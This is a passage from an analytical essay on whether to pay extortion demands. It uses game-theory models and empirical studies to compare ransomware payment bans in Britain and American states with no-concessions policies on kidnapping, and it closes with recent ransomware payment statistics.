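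Mallory might notice a ban that covers all his British targets but not one that covers only a few. Half of his thousand targets pay, and he makes a profit of 1,500 per round. Suppose fifty of the thousand are British and a ban covers ten of those. If five of the ten would otherwise have paid, his profit falls to 1,425. He could save 60 by leaving those ten alone, but finding out which ten they are might cost him more than that. A ban on all fifty would cut his profit to 1,125. He could then save 300 by removing every British address from his list, which takes almost no research.

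Real ransomware gangs would save less, because withholding a key takes no effort, but they would still save the effort of the attack. The Home Office notes that after police disrupted the LockBit gang in 2024, many of the criminals who had been using its software earned nothing despite spending a lot. But many criminals now rent ransomware for a share of the proceeds, which has made it cheaper to start, so their income may have to fall a long way before they stop.

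If the ban does deter selective attackers, some of them will attack somebody else. In IT Brew's *Why the UK's clampdown on ransomware could have unintended consequences* (2025), Tim Rawlins of the security company NCC Group predicts that they will target the millions of smaller organisations with weaker defences. He also expects some victims to pay in secret.

The Home Office calls this displacement a low risk because ransomware attacks are opportunistic. But if attackers don't distinguish between a hospital and a furniture shop, the ban won't deter them from attacking the hospital either. Those who do distinguish may attack the shop instead. The ministry therefore can't cite opportunism as a reason to expect little displacement if it also expects the ban to deter many attacks on hospitals by changing whom criminals choose.

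The same paper accepts that attacks on other sectors might increase, but argues that a targeted ban would still be worthwhile because essential services would suffer less. That may be right, since a shop can usually close for a week with less harm than a hospital can. Attacks might also move abroad, which the paper counts as a benefit to Britain.

### North Carolina and Florida

By the middle of 2022, North Carolina and Florida had banned public bodies from paying ransoms. The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022) describes North Carolina's law, the first of its kind in the United States, as covering state agencies, cities, counties, schools and the state university. These bodies may not communicate with the attackers either, and a state official said there were no exceptions. A sponsor of the law wanted to "take a target off of North Carolina's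 back". Florida forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities to pay or "otherwise comply with" a demand.

Brett Callow, a ransomware analyst at Emsisoft, expected the gangs to deliberately keep attacking both states, because if they stopped, other states would see that bans work and copy them. The player who attacks rocks to discourage others from turning into rocks has the same motive. This motive makes most sense for a gang large enough to lose a lot of money if more states pass bans, since a small gang could rely on its rivals to keep up the attacks. An opportunist would keep attacking both states without any such plan.

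Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, which owns The Record, feared that gangs would take the laws as a challenge. He said he was surprised not to have seen more attacks on North Carolina. He also pointed out that a ban gives attackers a new threat to make. If a school pays illegally, perhaps by disguising the ransom as a consultant's fee, the gang can demand more money to keep the payment secret.

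Callow made a prediction and Liska gave an impression within months of the laws' passing, so none of this amounts to an evaluation. To find out whether the bans deterred anyone, researchers would have to compare attacks on public bodies in the two states with attacks on similar bodies elsewhere, before and after the bans. Both states also made public bodies report attacks, so the recorded number could rise even if the true number fell. Britain plans to introduce compulsory reporting together with its ban and will have the same problem. Its figures already fluctuate widely, from 132 ransomware incidents reported to the data protection regulator in the last quarter of 2022 to 511 two quarters later.

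Even a careful comparison might find that the bans had little effect on attacks. According to Liska, American state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay. If attackers knew that, the bans barely changed how likely they thought payment was, so a failure to deter them would not prove that they ignore the chance of being paid.

### What one payment costs everyone else

Bob's calculations left out the harm that his payments do to other people. Dey and his co-author Atanu Lahiri made this harm the centre of their model. In the 2021 version, two similar firms each face some chance of an attack every year. A firm under attack can pay the ransom or refuse, which costs it more in the short run. The chance of an attack on either firm next year is

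*β*(1 + *nα*),

where *n* is the number of firms that paid this year, *β* is the chance if neither did, and *α* measures how strongly payments encourage attackers.

Suppose two firms each face a 10% chance of attack if neither paid the year before, 20% if one did and 30% if both did. The ransom is 10, and a loss next year counts for nine tenths as much as a loss today. If both firms pay whenever they are attacked, each payment raises each firm's chance of attack next year by ten percentage points, which costs each firm 0.9 × 10% × 10, or 0.90. The extra attacks lead to more payments, which encourage more attacks, bringing the total to about 1.10 for each firm.

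Paying costs a firm 11.10, the ransom plus its own future losses, and costs the two firms together 12.20. If refusing would cost 12, firms that care only about themselves each pay, although both would be better off if neither did, so a ban would help them both. If refusing would cost 20, paying is better even when the other firm's losses count, and a ban does harm.

| Cost of refusing, with a ransom of 10 | Without a ban | Effect of a ban |
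|---|---|---|
| Less than 10.99 | Both firms refuse | None |
| 10.99 to 11.10 | One pays and one refuses | Total losses fall, but the firm that would have paid loses more |
| 11.10 to 12.20 | Both pay | Both lose less |
| More than 12.20 | Both pay | Both lose more |

The range in which a ban helps grows with the number of firms, because each firm considers only its own share of the future losses. With a hundred similar firms, a firm that pays would ignore 99% of those losses. Dey compares this to a paper factory that pollutes a river without paying the fishermen downstream.

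If attackers don't distinguish between countries, any drop in attacks caused by British refusals to pay would benefit targets everywhere. Britain has fewer than a tenth of the victims, so it would get less than a tenth of that benefit while bearing all the harm from refusing. In 2023 Britain led a joint statement in which forty members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international group, agreed that institutions under their governments should not pay ransoms. An agreement like this makes more sense against opportunists than one country's ban because it affects more of the attackers' income.

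In the model, *α* measures how strongly attackers respond to the average. If attackers ignored payments, *α* would be zero, one firm's payment would not harm the other, and a ban could not help either firm. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* (Dey and Lahiri, 2025) is a later version of the model that covers any number of firms. Its supplement adds a separate term for attackers who single out firms that have paid before, which makes firms more willing to refuse but does not change the main conclusions.

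### Attackers who set the price

In 2021 Dey and Lahiri concluded that a complete ban would probably be excessive. A government rarely knows what refusing to pay would cost a firm, so it can't tell whether a ban would help. They preferred taxing ransoms or compensating firms that refuse. The later paper reaches a different conclusion for "strategic" attackers.

Dey and Lahiri call an attacker strategic if he adjusts the ransom to what the victim stands to lose and takes into account how many victims will pay at that price. An attacker who isn't strategic asks for a fixed sum. The term doesn't describe how the attacker picks victims, or whether he would have spared one he expected to refuse. A gang that breaks in at random, reads the victim's accounts and demands as much as it can get is strategic, even though it doesn't choose its victims. A gang that avoids organisations known for refusing,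 but asks everyone else for the same amount, is responsive without being strategic.

Whether a ban reduces losses depends partly on the size of the ransom, which determines how much a victim saves by paying. Suppose refusing costs a firm 100, and payments encourage attacks as strongly as in the two-firm example. If the attacker asks for 10, paying costs the two firms a total of 12.20, so a ban would increase the loss from each attack by about 88. If he asks for 90, the victim still pays, because the ransom and its own future losses come to slightly less than 100. But the other firm loses almost another 10, so the total is nearly 110 and a ban would save money. The attacker has taken nearly everything the victim could gain by paying, leaving too little to offset the other firm's loss. In the later model, a complete ban always reduces total losses when attackers are strategic.

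Taxes on ransoms and subsidies for refusing to pay work less well against strategic attackers. If the ransom is fixed, a large enough tax or subsidy stops firms from paying, so the government doesn't need a ban. But a strategic attacker lowers the ransom until paying is attractive again. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* warns that victims may then become more likely to pay than before.

Many real attackers do seem to adjust their prices. The Home Office cites research on criminals who charge different victims different amounts, and says that gangs take account of the fines a victim would face for losing personal data. So ransomware gangs may often set prices strategically while picking their victims at random. In that case, Dey and Lahiri's argument for a ban and RUSI's doubts about the British one can both be right, because the ban in the model covers every firm the attackers might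 hit, whereas Britain's would cover a small part of their market.

### Should hospitals be exempt?

In 2024 a gang attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests and other pathology services for London hospitals. Two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 operations and other procedures, and the disruption contributed to a patient's death, according to IT Brew. Faced with such harm, some hospital leaders will want to be able to pay. The organisations the Home Office spoke to widely agreed that payment is sometimes a victim's best option and should remain possible as a last resort.

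If a hospital faces a demand of 10 and harm of 1,000, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than one in a hundred of its potential attackers would attack even if it refused to pay. If MacColl is right that most cybercriminals are opportunists, the share is far higher. Dey and Lahiri reach a similar result for fixed ransoms. When some firms would lose much more than others by refusing, a ban on everyone hurts those firms too much, so Dey and Lahiri suggest exempting them.

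Britain plans nearly the opposite. It would ban payments by organisations whose failure would do the most harm, and leave ordinary companies free to pay. This makes sense if attackers choose their victims, because hospitals then gain most from being left alone. Otherwise, the ban takes away a last resort from the organisations most likely to need it. It also may not cover cases like Synnovis. Jen Ellis, an organiser of RUSI's workshop, told the BBC that the ban should be much broader, because an attack on a private supplier can disable an essential service.

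Exempting hospitals would also give selective attackers more reason to concentrate on them, because other public bodies could no longer pay. These attackers would then raise their demands above 10. At a demand of 900, refusing would be the better policy for the hospital unless about nine in ten of its potential attackers did not choose their victims.

A narrower exemption might allow payment only in an emergency. The Record reported in 2022 on a Pennsylvania bill that would have banned public bodies from paying unless the governor had declared a disaster. Attackers who knew of such a rule could expect a lawful payment only if they did enough damage to prompt a declaration.

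## What do no-concessions policies on kidnapping show?

Some governments have refused to bargain with kidnappers for half a century, much longer than any has banned ransomware payments. In March 1973, members of the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum. Their demands included the release of Senator Robert Kennedy's killer. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours after hearing this, the kidnappers murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Refusal has been American policy ever since, according to Jenkins's 2018 review for the research organisation RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*

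Britain's no-concessions policy is similar to the American one. Both cover concessions by the government itself. The American government discourages families and employers from paying ransoms but doesn't stop them.

### A kidnapper who might lose control

In *A simple game model of kidnapping*, Selten (1976) assumed that a kidnapper might kill his hostage out of anger at a low offer, even though he would gain nothing by it.

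Suppose a kidnapper takes Bob's brother and demands *C*. The brother's death would be as bad for the family as losing *D* = 1,000. If the family offers *x*, the chance that the kidnapper kills in anger is

*h*(1 − *x*/*C*),

where *h* is the chance if the family offers nothing. (*h* and *x* are not Selten's own letters.) Adding 1 to the offer costs the family 1 if the hostage survives, but makes his death less likely by *h*/*C*. The last unit of the full demand is worth paying if *h*(*D* − *C*)/*C* is at least 1. The family therefore pays in full as long as the demand is no more than *hD*/(1 + *h*).

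If *h* is 25%, that limit is 200. The table uses the formulas in *Kidnapping Model* with these figures and leaves out the police for now.

| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance of killing | Kidnapper's average takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 0% | 200 |
| 250 | 125 | 12.5% | 109 |
| 300 | 50 | 21% | 40 |
| 350 | 0 | 25% | 0 |

The kidnapper does best to demand 200. If the family could only pay the full demand or nothing, it would pay up to 250, based on Ellsberg's critical risk. But when the demand is above 200, the family does better to haggle and accept some risk.

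If *h* were zero, the family would offer nothing and the kidnapper would let the hostage go. He would foresee this and not kidnap anyone, so the crime pays only because he might lose control. He is still a responsive threatener, since he decides whether to kidnap by predicting the family's offer. If he knew a family would offer nothing, he would leave it alone. But in Selten's model the family chooses its offer after he has taken the hostage, and by then it is better off paying.

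In this calculation, police deter the kidnapper only through punishment. Recovering the ransom doesn't deter him, because the family will pay more if it may get the money back. Suppose the police have a 20% chance of catching him after he releases the hostage, and return the ransom if they do. The family is then willing to pay up to 250 instead of 200. The kidnapper keeps the 250 four times in five, so he still averages 200. If prison is as bad for him as losing 1,000, kidnapping stops being worthwhile once the chance of capture exceeds 20%.

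Selten assumed that the kidnapper is equally likely to be caught whether he kills or releases the hostage, so he never has a calculated reason to kill. *Kidnapping Model* lets the chance of capture differ between the two. If releasing the hostage makes capture much more likely, for instance because the hostage can describe him, the kidnapper may prefer to kill even after an acceptable offer. Paying such a kidnapper, a "double-crosser", does not save the hostage.

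### A pledge never to negotiate

A government can try to prevent kidnappings by spending money on security, which makes hostages harder to seize, and by pledging in advance not to negotiate. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (1988), Lapan and Sandler asked when a government would want to make such a pledge. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) explains that the pledge deters terrorists only if they believe it and gain nothing from a failed negotiation.

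Suppose a group has a two in three chance of seizing hostages if it tries. It values concessions at 10, a refusal at 0 and a failed attempt at -4. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the group thinks the government is more than 20% likely to give in.

The government can sincerely pledge not to give in and still miss that target, because it doesn't know beforehand whom the group will seize. If one possible hostage in four is important enough to make the government give in, a group that seizes people at random will attempt a kidnapping, and a group that can choose will go after the important people. The government has the same problem as Bob when he follows causal decision theory. He wants to be known for refusing but pays once the letter has arrived.

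Now suppose the group values the publicity from a refusal at 3. It then gains about 0.7 on average by attempting a kidnapping, even if it is certain that the government will refuse. Such a group is a blind threatener if concessions would save the hostages, and an unconditional harmer if it would kill them anyway. Security can still deter it. If guards reduce its chance of seizing anyone to one half, a group certain of a refusal loses 0.5 on average by trying.

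Jenkins gives several reasons why kidnappers might not care about a refusal. They may want hostages as shields against air strikes, or to frighten off foreign companies. Some make demands they know the government will reject, so that they can blame it when they kill the hostages. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, Islamic State (ISIS) waited many months before demanding ransoms for its hostages in Syria, then reportedly asked for €100 million for the American journalist James Foley.

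### Half a century of American refusals

The Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland lists 356 kidnappings of Americans from 1970 to 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. Jenkins finds no clear pattern in these figures. They cover only three years before the policy began and average about eight cases a year, so even a substantial effect would be hard to see.

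Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out eighteen of the kidnappings, and probably didn't understand American policy. In another 118 cases nobody identified the kidnappers. Jenkins thinks most were criminals who wanted cash and didn't mind whether a government or a family paid. These criminals may well respond to what families and employers do, but the government's refusal doesn't change how much they can collect from them.

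Some kidnappers had reason to doubt that the United States would keep to its policy. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran so that it would persuade its allies in Lebanon to free American hostages. The kidnappers freed some hostages but took others, so they still had people to trade.

RAND's early research compared countries in Latin America. Brazil freed 15 prisoners to recover the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused to release anyone, so Brazil's concessions may not explain why they continued there. In both countries, kidnappings ended after the security forces crushed the guerrillas with mass arrests and torture. Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers and destroying their organisations does most to reduce kidnapping. As Selten's model would predict, kidnapping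 became rare in the United States once the police caught nearly everyone who tried it, even though families usually paid ransoms and the government let them.

The best sign that some kidnappers were responsive comes from Argentina. When the government refused concessions, the guerrillas turned from officials to company executives, whose employers paid. The guerrillas' ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. So the refusal probably protected officials but put executives in more danger.

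Even the apparent successes of refusing concessions are uncertain. Uruguayan guerrillas held the British ambassador for eight months in 1971 and released him without getting any prisoners in return, which people took as a success for refusing concessions. In 2002 a British newspaper reported that a secret payment of £42,000 had freed him.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

In 2012 an American Treasury official, David Cohen, claimed that kidnappers had begun to avoid Americans and Britons because they knew they wouldn't get a ransom. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, tested the claim by comparing the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union, and with ten countries that reportedly make concessions, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They modelled the number of kidnappings each month as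 varying randomly around an underlying rate, and looked for dates when that rate changed.

Brandt and his colleagues found, as Jenkins reports their results, that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. They conclude that by refusing concessions, the United States and Britain avoided an 87% rise in the typical rate at which their citizens were kidnapped after 2001. The researchers still expect terrorists to kidnap some Americans and Britons out of grievance or for publicity.

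The groups differ less in what kidnappers actually obtained than in their official policies:

| Nationality of hostages | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, people who kidnapped Americans got concessions slightly more often than those who kidnapped citizens of the ten conceding countries. Jenkins suggests that other governments' concessions and the secret deal with Iran may explain this. The later figures fit the official policies better, but European governments generally deny paying, so unreported payments could distort these figures too.

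Arin, Feess and Reich (2011) also found a link between negotiation and terrorism, using 1,448 hostage incidents in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. In their yearly data, a 10% rise in the rate at which governments negotiated was associated with about 7% more terrorist activity. But governments can negotiate without conceding, and a government may negotiate more because a strong terrorist group has left it little choice.

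Violence can increase after concessions even if the concessions didn't make it look profitable. In *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, Bueno de Mesquita (2005) proposed that moderates accept a government's offer, leaving the extremists in control. This explanation fits political settlements better than cash ransoms. But if it is what happened, a reputation for refusing would not have deterred the later attacks in the way it deters Alice.

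### What happens to the hostages

In 2009 al-Qaeda's North African branch held a British tourist, Edwin Dyer, along with Swiss and German tourists. Britain refused the group's demands, and the group killed Dyer. It released the others, reportedly for about €8 million.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) looked for the same difference in a larger sample. The think tank used public sources to list 1,185 Westerners taken hostage abroad by terrorists, militants or pirates from 2001 to 2016. Captors murdered 90 of them, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons, although Americans made up about a fifth of the hostages. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans.

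Missing information affects some of the comparisons. New America counts 43% of American hostages as dead, still captive or unaccounted for, compared with 19% of all Westerners. Without the unknown outcomes, the figures fall to 28% and 12%, but the American figure is still more than twice as high.

The policy of refusing concessions may not explain the whole gap, because jihadists were especially hostile to the United States, which was fighting them in several countries. ISIS released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages in Syria, while all four Americans died in captivity, three of them murdered. That comparison involves the same captors but doesn't account for their greater hostility to the United States. In *Held Hostage* (2015), a West Point study, Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Westerners. Using the same data, Jenkins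 reports that jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6%. Britain's policy was the same in both cases, so the captors' aims must matter a great deal, though private ransoms may also have saved some of the hostages held by other groups.

In 2010 France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data came after a failed raid that year. Because France combined refusal with military action, these figures can't show how many deaths refusal caused. When jihadists held the hostage, 20% of rescue attempts ended in the hostage's death. In 2014, Pierre Korkie, a South African, died during an American raid in Yemen hours before his captors were due to release him for $200,000. Christopher Mellon, the New America study's main author, told PBS that conceding countries such as Germany and Spain lacked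 the military capacity for rescues. Their hostages may therefore have fared better partly because nobody tried to rescue them.

### Finding out the nationality afterwards

Dyer's kidnappers took people of three nationalities at once, and British policy is very unlikely to have been their reason. In New America's *Should the U.S. Government Pay Ransom Money?* (2017), Peter Bergen, another of its researchers, says kidnappers don't necessarily know that someone is American when they take him. Some criminal gangs take any foreigner they can and sell him to a terrorist group, which decides how to use him.

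These kidnappers respond to the average payoff from taking a Westerner. About three in ten of the hostages on New America's list were American or British. Suppose nobody ever paid for them and somebody paid for everyone else. A kidnapper who could tell only that his targets were Westerners would still collect a ransom seven times in ten. The refusals would reduce his income but give him no reason to leave Americans alone. Once he knew a hostage's nationality, however, he could treat an American differently, so the policy could affect which hostages died even if it had no effect on who was kidnapped.

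New America found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken. Kidnappers took 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. Loertscher and Milton also found little sign that jihadists chose victims by nationality. But kidnapping totals don't show how many people from each country were within the kidnappers' reach. If a region had 10,000 Americans and 2,000 French people, and kidnappers took 30 Americans and 12 French, the American total would be higher even though each French person ran twice the risk. A single incident can also change the ranking, since one in Niger accounted for 22 of the Italians in Loertscher and Milton's data.

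Brandt and his colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking at how each group's rate changed over time. Their result could hold even if kidnappers didn't recognise nationalities. Kidnappers who have collected several ransoms can afford more men and vehicles, and will take more of whoever is nearby. If many of those people are French, kidnappings of French citizens will rise after France pays. France's payments would then also put Americans in the area at greater risk, and an American refusal to pay would protect French people as much as Americans.

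Refusing to pay can both reduce kidnappings and make each hostage more likely to be killed, so a government needs to weigh the two effects together. Suppose kidnappers take 100 people from a country that refuses, and would take 87% more if it paid. At the rates for jihadist groups, they would kill 47 of the 100, but only about 22 of the 187 (12%). Refusing would then have to prevent nearly three quarters of kidnappings before it saved any hostages' lives. But if most of the difference in killings comes from hatred of the United States rather than from refusing to pay, refusing could save lives. With the same increase in kidnappings, fewer hostages die under a policy of refusal as long as it raises the chance of being killed from 12% to no more than about 22%. None of the studies separates the effect of refusing from that of hatred well enough to tell. The calculation also leaves out anyone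 the terrorists kill using the ransom money, which counts in favour of refusing.

### Italy freezes families' money

A gang that kidnaps people in its own country can usually find out who its victims are and what their families own. It also has to hide and feed a hostage for weeks or months, so it has more reason than a ransomware gang to check that somebody will pay. Preventing families from paying ought to work better against such gangs than against kidnappers who seize any foreigner they find.

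Italy tried this in 1991 with a law that froze the assets of victims' families. Most of the fall in kidnappings came before the law, as Lesmes and Liska (2024) point out in *What is Old is New Again*, although officials said that kidnappings fell after it. Lesmes and Liska take their figures from the political scientists Cristina Barbieri and Vittorio Mete, and could not confirm them elsewhere. Reported kidnappings peaked at 73 in 1977 and had dropped below 10 by 1990. There were 12 in 1991. The number returned to its 1990 level the next year, rose again in 1993 and tapered off after 1994.

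The law therefore can't explain most of the decline, though it may have helped to end what remained. Barbieri and Mete think the law influenced criminal groups' decisions, but that the drug trade had also become a more convenient way to make money. In the early 1970s, the Sicilian mafia had forbidden its members to kidnap because kidnappings drew the police to Sicily. Italy had also tried milder measures before 1991, including bans on ransoms and kidnap insurance and, in some cases, freezing bank accounts, according to Jenkins. Some of these measures targeted rich families who faked kidnappings to evade taxes and currency controls.

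Some families continued to pay ransoms illegally, and the government didn't know how many. Families that planned to pay had a reason not to report a kidnapping, because the authorities could then freeze their money. Some of the fall in recorded kidnappings after 1991 may therefore be due to families reporting fewer of them.

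## How does widespread refusal change who makes threats?

Most of Italy's kidnapping gangs had already given up by the time the country froze families' assets, perhaps because drugs were an easier way to make money. A threatener who needs an income can quit like this without learning how a particular victim would respond. So if enough targets refuse, they can drive out some threateners whom none of them could have deterred alone.

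Suppose everyone in Bob's town starts refusing on the same day, and word gets around. The Alices stop at once because they now expect refusals. The Mallorys keep writing for a while, but they live on what they collect, so every month some of them run out of money or find other work. A third group continues because its members value the harm or don't need the income. It might include a man who ruins people out of anger, a hacker on a government salary, and the author of a program that keeps erasing disks at no cost to its author.

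The table starts with 100 threats a month, 60 of them from Alices, 35 from Mallorys and 5 from the third group. The Mallorys' threats fall by an assumed 30% a month, and the table leaves out the Alices' mistakes.

| | Alices | Mallorys | Third group | Third group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before anyone refuses** | 60 | 35 | 5 | 5% |
| **Once word gets around** | 0 | 35 | 5 | 13% |
| **3 months later** | 0 | 12 | 5 | 29% |
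| **6 months later** | 0 | 4 | 5 | 55% |
| **12 months later** | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 91% |

After a year, refusal has prevented more than nine threats in ten, but it can't prevent most of those that remain.

### When blind threats stop being profitable

Suppose a share *x* of Mallory's targets refuse. He spends *a* on threatening each target, collects *C* from those who pay, and spends *k* on exposing those who don't. His average profit per target is

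(1 − *x*)*C* − *xk* − *a*,

so he loses money when

*x* > (*C* − *a*)/(*C* + *k*).

With the original costs of 1 for a letter and 5 for an exposure, the limit is still 60%. If a letter costs 2 and an exposure costs 1, the limit rises to 8/11, or about 73%.

If both costs fall to 0.1, 98% of targets have to refuse before the threatener loses money. A threat that costs nothing to make or carry out never loses money, so a threatener who wants only money can still end up in the third group.

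Mallory may stop before he starts losing money if he could earn more elsewhere. If other work would bring him 1 in the time it takes to threaten one person, he gives up once 64% refuse, rather than at 73%. But he may carry on at a loss because he has savings or hopes the next round will go better. And when he leaves, a newcomer who hasn't learned that the business is unprofitable may take his place.

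### The cost of getting there

Refusing brings large losses while the Mallorys are still around. Suppose each person in the town gets one threat a month, which demands 10 and does 100 in damage if refused. This leaves out the Alices, whose immediate departure would make refusing look better. If everyone pays, each person loses 10 a month forever. If everyone refuses and threats fall by 30% a month, each person loses 100 in the first month, 70 in the second and 49 in the third. Each person loses more per month by refusing than by paying for the first seven months, and the total loss from refusing stays higher for almost three years.

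Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much people care about later losses. Let *δ* be the weight they give to a loss next month compared with the same loss today. The total weighted loss is *C*/(1 − *δ*) from paying and *D*/(1 − 0.7*δ*) from refusing.

| *δ* | Always pay | Always refuse | Refuse, but 5% of threats never disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 326 | 809 |
| 0.98 | 500 | 318 | 553 |
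| 0.95 | 200 | 299 | 384 |

Refusing is better if *δ* is above about 0.968. When *δ* is 0.98, a loss a year away counts for 78% as much as a loss today, and when it is 0.95, the loss counts for 54%. A manager who expects to change jobs soon may give later losses less weight, and so prefer to pay even when refusing would be better for the organisation.

The last column shows how much a few persistent threateners matter. At a weight of 0.98, refusing leads to greater losses than giving in if even 4% of the original threats never disappear. As people become more patient, this limit rises towards 10%, the ratio of the demand to the damage.

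This assumes that the persistent threateners would stop if the target paid. If they would take the money and do the harm anyway, paying costs 750 instead of 500 at a weight of 0.98, and refusing is better again.

It also assumes that everyone refuses together. If Bob refuses alone, the number of threats doesn't fall, and he loses 5,000 at that weight instead of 500.

### Extortioners among refusers

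In an online exchange about decision theory, one commenter suggested that an extortioner does best by threatening people regardless of the chance of success. Another replied that this works only if the chance was already fairly high, because an unconditional extortioner surrounded by people who refuse will start a war and lose it. Someone then pointed out that a person who always refuses will fare just as badly among unconditional extortioners.

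Both outcomes are possible with Mallory. If all thousand people on his list refuse, he spends 3,000 a round, at 2 per letter and 1 per exposure, and collects nothing. With savings of 9,000, his money runs out after three rounds, but by then each refuser has lost 300, as much as thirty payments. By contrast, a lone refuser facing a hundred Mallorys loses 10,000, while someone who pays loses 1,000. The refuser barely reduces their income, so he is likely to give up before they do.

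Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) modelled a related contest in *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, where players meet repeatedly and can cooperate or defect each time. An extortioner cooperates just often enough to make full cooperation its partner's best reply, while keeping the larger share of the gains. In a large population, extortioners don't last, partly because they do badly against one another. They do better when the two sides come from separate populations. The side that evolves more slowly then benefits, because the other side adapts to it.

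Threateners and targets are also separate populations. By analogy, targets are more likely to end up giving in if threateners are slow to abandon an unprofitable method. But the model doesn't include demands or threatened damage, so we can't use it to estimate how many people would have to refuse.

Neither side may win for good. After the Mallorys have left Bob's town, he may still meet the old program, and he loses 100 if he refuses and 10 if he pays. If nobody can see who pays, each person is better off paying it quietly. But once more than about 27% of people would also pay a blackmailer, Mallory can make money again and the blackmail letters resume. If threateners can see who pays, the Alices will go to those people first, which gives each person a reason to keep refusing.

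### Fewer ransoms, more attacks

Ransomware victims have become much less willing to pay. Among clients of Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with attackers, the average share that paid fell from 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025, according to its parent company, Veeam. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, has also found a fall.

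| Share of victims who paid | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coveware's clients** | 41% | 37% | 30% | 24% |
| **Chainalysis's estimate** | 79% | 72% | 64% | 29% |

The two series differ too much to give a reliable level for any year. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) warns that Coveware's cases are not a representative sample. It puts the rate for the second quarter of 2026 at 19%, the lowest Coveware has recorded. The rate rose slightly in the third quarter.

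Ransomware attackers are still active. They listed 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter, according to Check Point figures in Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The number of groups with at least one listed victim rose from 91 to 117 in three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks, 61% more than a year earlier, though victims had confirmed only 247 of them.

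These lists can grow just because more victims refuse, since gangs mostly name victims who haven't paid. If the share who paid fell from 77% to 24%, the same number of attacks would produce more than three times as many refusals. But from 2024 to 2025, the fall in the share of Coveware's clients who paid would have lengthened the lists by only about 9%, while claimed attacks rose by 50%. Some entries are also old. Help Net Security reports that a group called DeadLock published a batch of apparently earlier cases in July 2026.

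Official American figures, which don't rely on what gangs claim, also show hardly any fall. The Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN (2025), received reports of 1,512 incidents in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024.

The attackers' total income has also stayed fairly steady. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis's estimate of about $820 million for 2025, 8% below the $892 million for 2024. But Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it as it identified more payments, and it expects the 2025 total to rise to $900 million in the same way. The first estimates for the two years are almost equal, while claimed attacks rose by half, so attackers earned about a third less per attack.

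### Why the attackers haven't gone broke

With costs of 2 and 1 and a demand of 10, Mallory needs 27% of victims to pay, so he would lose money at the 24% payment rate Coveware reported for 2025. Real attackers have much lower costs relative to what they collect. Many buy access to a victim's network from another criminal. The Record cites an average price of $439 for that access in 2026, down from about $1,400 in 2023, and a median ransom of $59,565 in 2025. At that ransom, an attacker with no other costs would break even if one victim in 136 paid. At the 2023 access price, he would have needed one in 43.

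The attacker still has to put in time and give a share of each ransom to whoever supplies the ransomware, but that share can shrink. Attackers who use a gang's software usually keep 70% to 80% of the ransom, and a newer gang, The Gentlemen, lets them keep 90%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). An attacker who moves from 75% to 90% earns a fifth more from each ransom, so he is no worse off if one in six of his paying victims starts refusing.

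Suppliers can also charge attackers a subscription, which brings in money even when victims refuse. This can't last if no subscriber ever collects a ransom, but new subscribers may keep signing up for some time.

The gang Clop has come close to testing what a blind threatener does as its victims stop paying. It exploits an unknown flaw in widely used business software, steals data from as many organisations as it can reach, and demands money from each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates the results:

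| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | Almost 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | Almost 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded |

The share of victims who paid fell by seven eighths between the second and third campaigns, but the number who paid probably doubled, from 20–30 to 50–75, so Clop could reasonably have thought the method still worked. After the Cleo campaign, it attacked users of Oracle's business software in 2025, again with very poor results. Comparitech still counted 48 attacks by Clop in the third quarter of 2026, up from one in the previous quarter.

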